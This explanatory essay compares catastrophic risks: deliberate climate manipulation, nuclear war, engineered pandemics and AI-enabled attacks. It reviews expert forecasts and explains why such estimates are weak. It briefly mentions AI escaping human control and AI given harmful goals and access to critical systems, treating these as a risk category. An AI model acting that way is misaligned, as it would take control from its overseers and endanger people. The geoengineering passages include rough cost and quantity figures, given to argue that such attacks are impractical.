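Climate change is a by-product of billions of people burning fuel, clearing forests and raising cattle, so it belongs in a comparison of ways to attack people only if someone changes the climate on purpose to do harm. The World Health Organization has estimated that climate change will cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. That is more each year than the highest estimate for the two atomic bombs dropped on Japan combined, but none of these deaths would result from misuse.

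### Changing the climate on purpose

From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the monsoon and wash out North Vietnam's supply routes. Partly in reaction, countries began signing the Environmental Modification Convention in 1977. Its members promise not to use environmental changes as a weapon against each other if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. An attack on the global climate would clearly meet that threshold. But fewer than 80 countries have joined, and the treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach must complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block action.

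The best-known way to change the climate quickly is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, where they reflect sunlight. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 did this naturally and cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. In 2018 Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated that a programme that started small and grew over 15 years would cost an average of about $2.25 billion a year, which dozens of governments could afford.

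It would still make a poor weapon. The attacker would need a fleet of specially designed high-altitude aircraft and thousands of flights a year, which other countries could easily see, and the cooling would affect the attacker's own harvests. A more selective attack is conceivable, since in climate models, cooling only the northern hemisphere can cause drought in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Better AI might predict such regional effects more accurately, but the attacker would still need the aircraft, and other countries could still shoot them down.

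An attacker might do more harm by stopping someone else's cooling programme. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so a country has to keep replacing them. If a programme were offsetting one degree of warming and ended suddenly, most of that degree would return within about a decade, roughly four times as fast as the world is warming now. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that this "termination shock" would be fairly easy to avoid, because governments would have months to restart the flights and could keep spare aircraft in several countries. No programme today is large enough to make such sabotage worthwhile.

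### Could any of these routes end humanity?

RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering. Michael Vermeer, one of the RAND scientists behind the study, wrote about it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* for Scientific American. He regards pandemics and nuclear war as more tangible concerns than AI doom.

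The RAND team judged nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction, even with a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail, because people are too numerous and widely scattered. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the team also thought climate change was unlikely to cause extinction and that pandemics were a bigger threat. But even a germ that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, so someone trying to cause extinction would also have to find the survivors.

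RAND's geoengineering case involved heating the planet rather than cooling it, by releasing industrial gases that trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide. A tonne of sulphur hexafluoride, one of the strongest, warms the planet about as much over a century as 24,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Releasing 100 million tonnes would therefore roughly match the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have emitted since 1850. The world now releases about 9,000 tonnes of the gas a year, so an attacker would need more than 10,000 years' worth of current emissions, and would have to build a huge chemical industry without anyone stopping it.

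*RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) reports that a RAND team found AI unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but capable of great devastation if someone programmed it to cause harm, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions. The second finding matters more for catastrophic misuse, because a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction. A nuclear war that spared a tenth of humanity would not cause extinction, but it would kill more than seven billion people.

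### The estimates

Several researchers have tried to quantify these risks. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gave his own odds of an existential catastrophe in the next century. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term political and economic questions, and rewarded them for good forecasts and persuasive arguments. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023.

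For the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent survey, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers.

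| Who was asked | When | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from nuclear war | By 2120 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | The same from climate change | By 2120 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | The same from an engineered pandemic | By 2120 | 1 in 30 |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | The same from AI with aims hostile to ours | By 2120 | 1 in 10 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | At least 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Nuclear 4%, AI 2.1%, engineered germs 0.8% |
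| Tournament experts | 2022 | The same | By 2100 | Nuclear 8%, AI 12%, engineered germs 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Human extinction | By 2100 | Nuclear 0.07%, AI 0.4% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | Human extinction | By 2100 | Nuclear 0.6%, AI 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent loss of human power | No limit | 5% |
| Biology and biosecurity experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Published 2025 | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | The year 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% with specified AI abilities |
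| AI risk experts (Saeri and colleagues) | Late 2025 | AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | 21%, or 12% with mitigations |

The figures from 2020 to 2023 are now mostly of historical interest. The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, and its participants expected slower progress than occurred. When the Forecasting Research Institute later checked the short-term forecasts, it found that superforecasters had given AI an average chance of 2.3% of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts had given it 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. The participants could still be right about extinction, but their estimates for AI rested partly on a timetable that proved wrong.

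The tournament also shows how much a ranking depends on the size of the disaster. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. Climate change is even harder to rank. The tournament's main list of causes left it out. At 250,000 extra deaths a year, it would kill a million people in four years, so it would be nearly certain to meet the Delphi study's threshold. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is for a far worse and much less likely outcome.

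### The two recent studies

The 2025 epidemic study comes closest to measuring marginal risk, because the same people gave a figure with and without the AI abilities. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 14% if the higher figure applied every year, compared with about 3% at the lower figure. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people, the minimum for it to count, the extra risk would amount to 1,200 expected deaths a year. The baseline covers all human-caused epidemics, including any that start with a laboratory accident rather than an attack.

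One of the specified abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most of the experts had not expected this before 2030, but the Institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it. The experts might now want to raise their baseline estimate, but they might also have put too much weight on the test, since o3 was one of the main models in the 2025 laboratory trial, where chatbots gave novices little measurable help. With safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders, the experts' median fell back to 0.4%.

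Righetti's model of lone attackers and very small groups gave a similar increase in the yearly risk, at a cost of about $100 billion a year. The two results support each other less than they seem to, because Righetti's model also draws on expert judgement and both depend on a hypothetical level of AI ability.

The Delphi study's 21% is much more alarming, but it covers more than mass deaths. A catastrophe in the study could be a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or severe harm to something like democracy or privacy. Ten cyberattacks as costly as NotPetya would reach the financial threshold, possibly without killing anyone. The study therefore doesn't show how likely AI is to help someone kill a million people by 2030.

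Even so, the answers look high. Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In the business-as-usual case, 18 of the 24 AI risks received at least 10% for catastrophe. With "pragmatic" mitigations, every risk still received at least 5%, even discrimination and loss of privacy. If the risks were independent, 24 chances of 5% would give a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way, because the risks are probably correlated and they did not ask about the total. But the method may have pushed the answers up. People asked to divide points among several categories tend to put some in each, and putting just five in the catastrophic category means a 1-in-20 chance of catastrophe.

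The comparison between risks is more informative than the percentages. Experts rated weapons and cyberattacks among the three most severe risks, and 27% chose them as a top concern, more than chose any other risk on the list. With mitigations, the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell by nine percentage points, one of the larger drops. That suggests they thought governments and companies could reduce the danger, although Saeri and colleagues note that high figures also have more room to fall.

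### Misuse and loss of control

Most figures for "AI risk" can't be compared directly with figures for nuclear war, because they combine the risk of people using AI to do harm with the risk of AI escaping human control. Ord's 1 in 10 is for AI whose aims conflict with ours, so it is mainly about loss of control. A terrorist attack with a virus made using AI would fall under engineered pandemics, which he puts at 1 in 30. Ord's AI figure is a hundred times his nuclear figure, but that ratio doesn't measure how dangerous AI misuse is compared with nuclear war.

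The Delphi study has one category for deliberate use, weapons and cyberattacks, and another for the dangerous capabilities of AI systems. The second, which covers harm from misuse, loss of control or accident, also received about 21%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI-assisted biological weapon could plausibly belong in both, so adding the two figures would count some of the same attacks twice.

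The same mistake happens when someone adds "AI" to a list that already includes pandemics and nuclear war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a deliberate pandemic in the next decade is 1% without AI and 3% with it. One analyst lists deliberate pandemics at 3% and another lists AI misuse at 2%. Both are right, but the total is 3%, because the first figure already includes the second. The overlap grows if the second analyst includes every attacker who used AI, even those who would have succeeded without it. A nuclear war that began because one country feared another's AI could be counted three times, under nuclear war, AI and great-power conflict.

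One solution is to sort disasters by what kills people and treat AI as something that changes the likelihood of each. Wilfred Wan, who directs research on weapons of mass destruction at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, does this in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*. He says new technology lowers the barriers to obtaining, delivering and using such weapons, but he gives no probabilities. He worries less about AI in nuclear command systems than about the growing overlap between conventional and nuclear forces. His example is Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers in June 2025, which Russia could have taken for a Western attempt to weaken its nuclear forces.

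A RAND report on global catastrophic risk lists AI beside nuclear war, pandemics, sudden climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. It finds that the overall risk has been rising and will probably rise further. It also discusses how AI can amplify other dangers, for instance by giving useful information to malicious people. Anyone adding up the risks has to decide whether to count deaths from an amplified danger under AI or under that danger.

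### Why the numbers are weak

Nobody has yet killed thousands of people with a weapon they needed AI to make, so forecasters have no past cases to count. Capable AI has existed for only a few years, and the rule of three shows that such a short record without disasters can rule out little.

Forecasters normally earn trust by being right about many events, but that hardly works for rare ones. On Metaculus, a website that scores people's predictions, users gave one AI safety question a 1% chance of resolving "yes", and it resolved "no". Someone who had said 0.1% would have received almost the same score. Telling the two forecasts apart would take hundreds of similar questions. Across 300 of them, we would expect about three disasters if the chance were 1% and probably none if it were 0.1%. Nobody can test forecasts of a civilisation-threatening pandemic this way, because there are not 300 separate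 occasions to check them against.

The samples are also small and unrepresentative. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, but each rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues, 20% completed the survey. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to study its dangers and to answer questions about them. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15% to 27.5%, but it reflects only how much answers varied between experts and doesn't account for any bias they share.

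Superforecasters have better records than experts on short-term questions but usually know less about virology or AI. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups argued for months and barely changed each other's minds. According to the Delphi study, participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, far below 21%. Much of that gap arises because those tournaments defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths.

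Experts' estimates depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others for the chance that this would happen because people failed to control AI. The median was 10%, even though a disaster with one particular cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. Mentioning a cause apparently made the disaster easier to imagine.

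Ratings given in words avoid false precision, but readers can misinterpret them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates how AI will affect catastrophic terrorism without giving a single percentage. It predicts a meaningful increase in expected harm, and calls it a "realistic possibility" that AI will make attacks worse by helping attackers coordinate. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a chance of roughly 40% to 50%, but many readers would take it to mean a much lower one.

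### Scenarios that insurers can price

Some researchers want to improve the list of possible disasters before anyone estimates the risk. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. An estimate based only on history leaves out the last two groups. The researchers propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Repeating the exercise would gradually move disasters from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

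The underwriters would use a standard insurance model that separates how often disasters happen from how much each costs. If a type of attack happens once every 100 years on average and costs $200 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. People have to state both numbers to use this simple model, and doing so may reveal that a scenario that sounds terrifying needs so many unlikely steps that its expected loss is small.

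In 2024 the American government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a terrorist car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that the government should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. However, insurers in the Atlanta exercise assumed the attack would happen and estimated only its cost. Estimating how often people will attempt such attacks is harder, and underwriters' experience with fires and storms helps little.

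Stories can also mislead. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, warn officials against using fictional scenarios, war games and science fiction to predict what AI will do. Each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten details and each has an 80% chance of being right given the earlier ones, the whole story has about an 11% chance of being right. Carpenter and colleagues try to limit this problem by keeping the writers who invent the disasters independent of the underwriters who estimate their probability.

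### Nine predictions about AI-enabled terrorism

The Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and ask why. In this one, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich imagine the first major terrorist attack that AI made possible, and trace it back to mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments. They describe two hypothetical attacks and make nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

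Pazzanese (2026) interviewed Casper about the work in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The team counts an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, as California's law does. Casper expects the attack to be biological, chemical or cyber, which developers and government institutes already test for, and the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. The team hopes to help prevent the attack or, failing that, to speed up an informed response so that it doesn't happen again.

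Such predictions are easier to check than a probability for the year 2100. A major attack with AI-guided drones, for example, would count against Casper's first expectation. The second is harder to prove wrong, because only an attack using a well-safeguarded closed model would contradict it, and after a successful attack almost any safeguards would look poor. To test it properly, people would have to agree beforehand on which models count as well safeguarded.

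The predictions also describe what the first attack will look like rather than how likely it is. All nine could come true whether the yearly chance was 1% or 20%. And because the threshold is 50 casualties, the first major event could be an attack the size of a bombing, which would be little evidence of whether anyone can kill many thousands.
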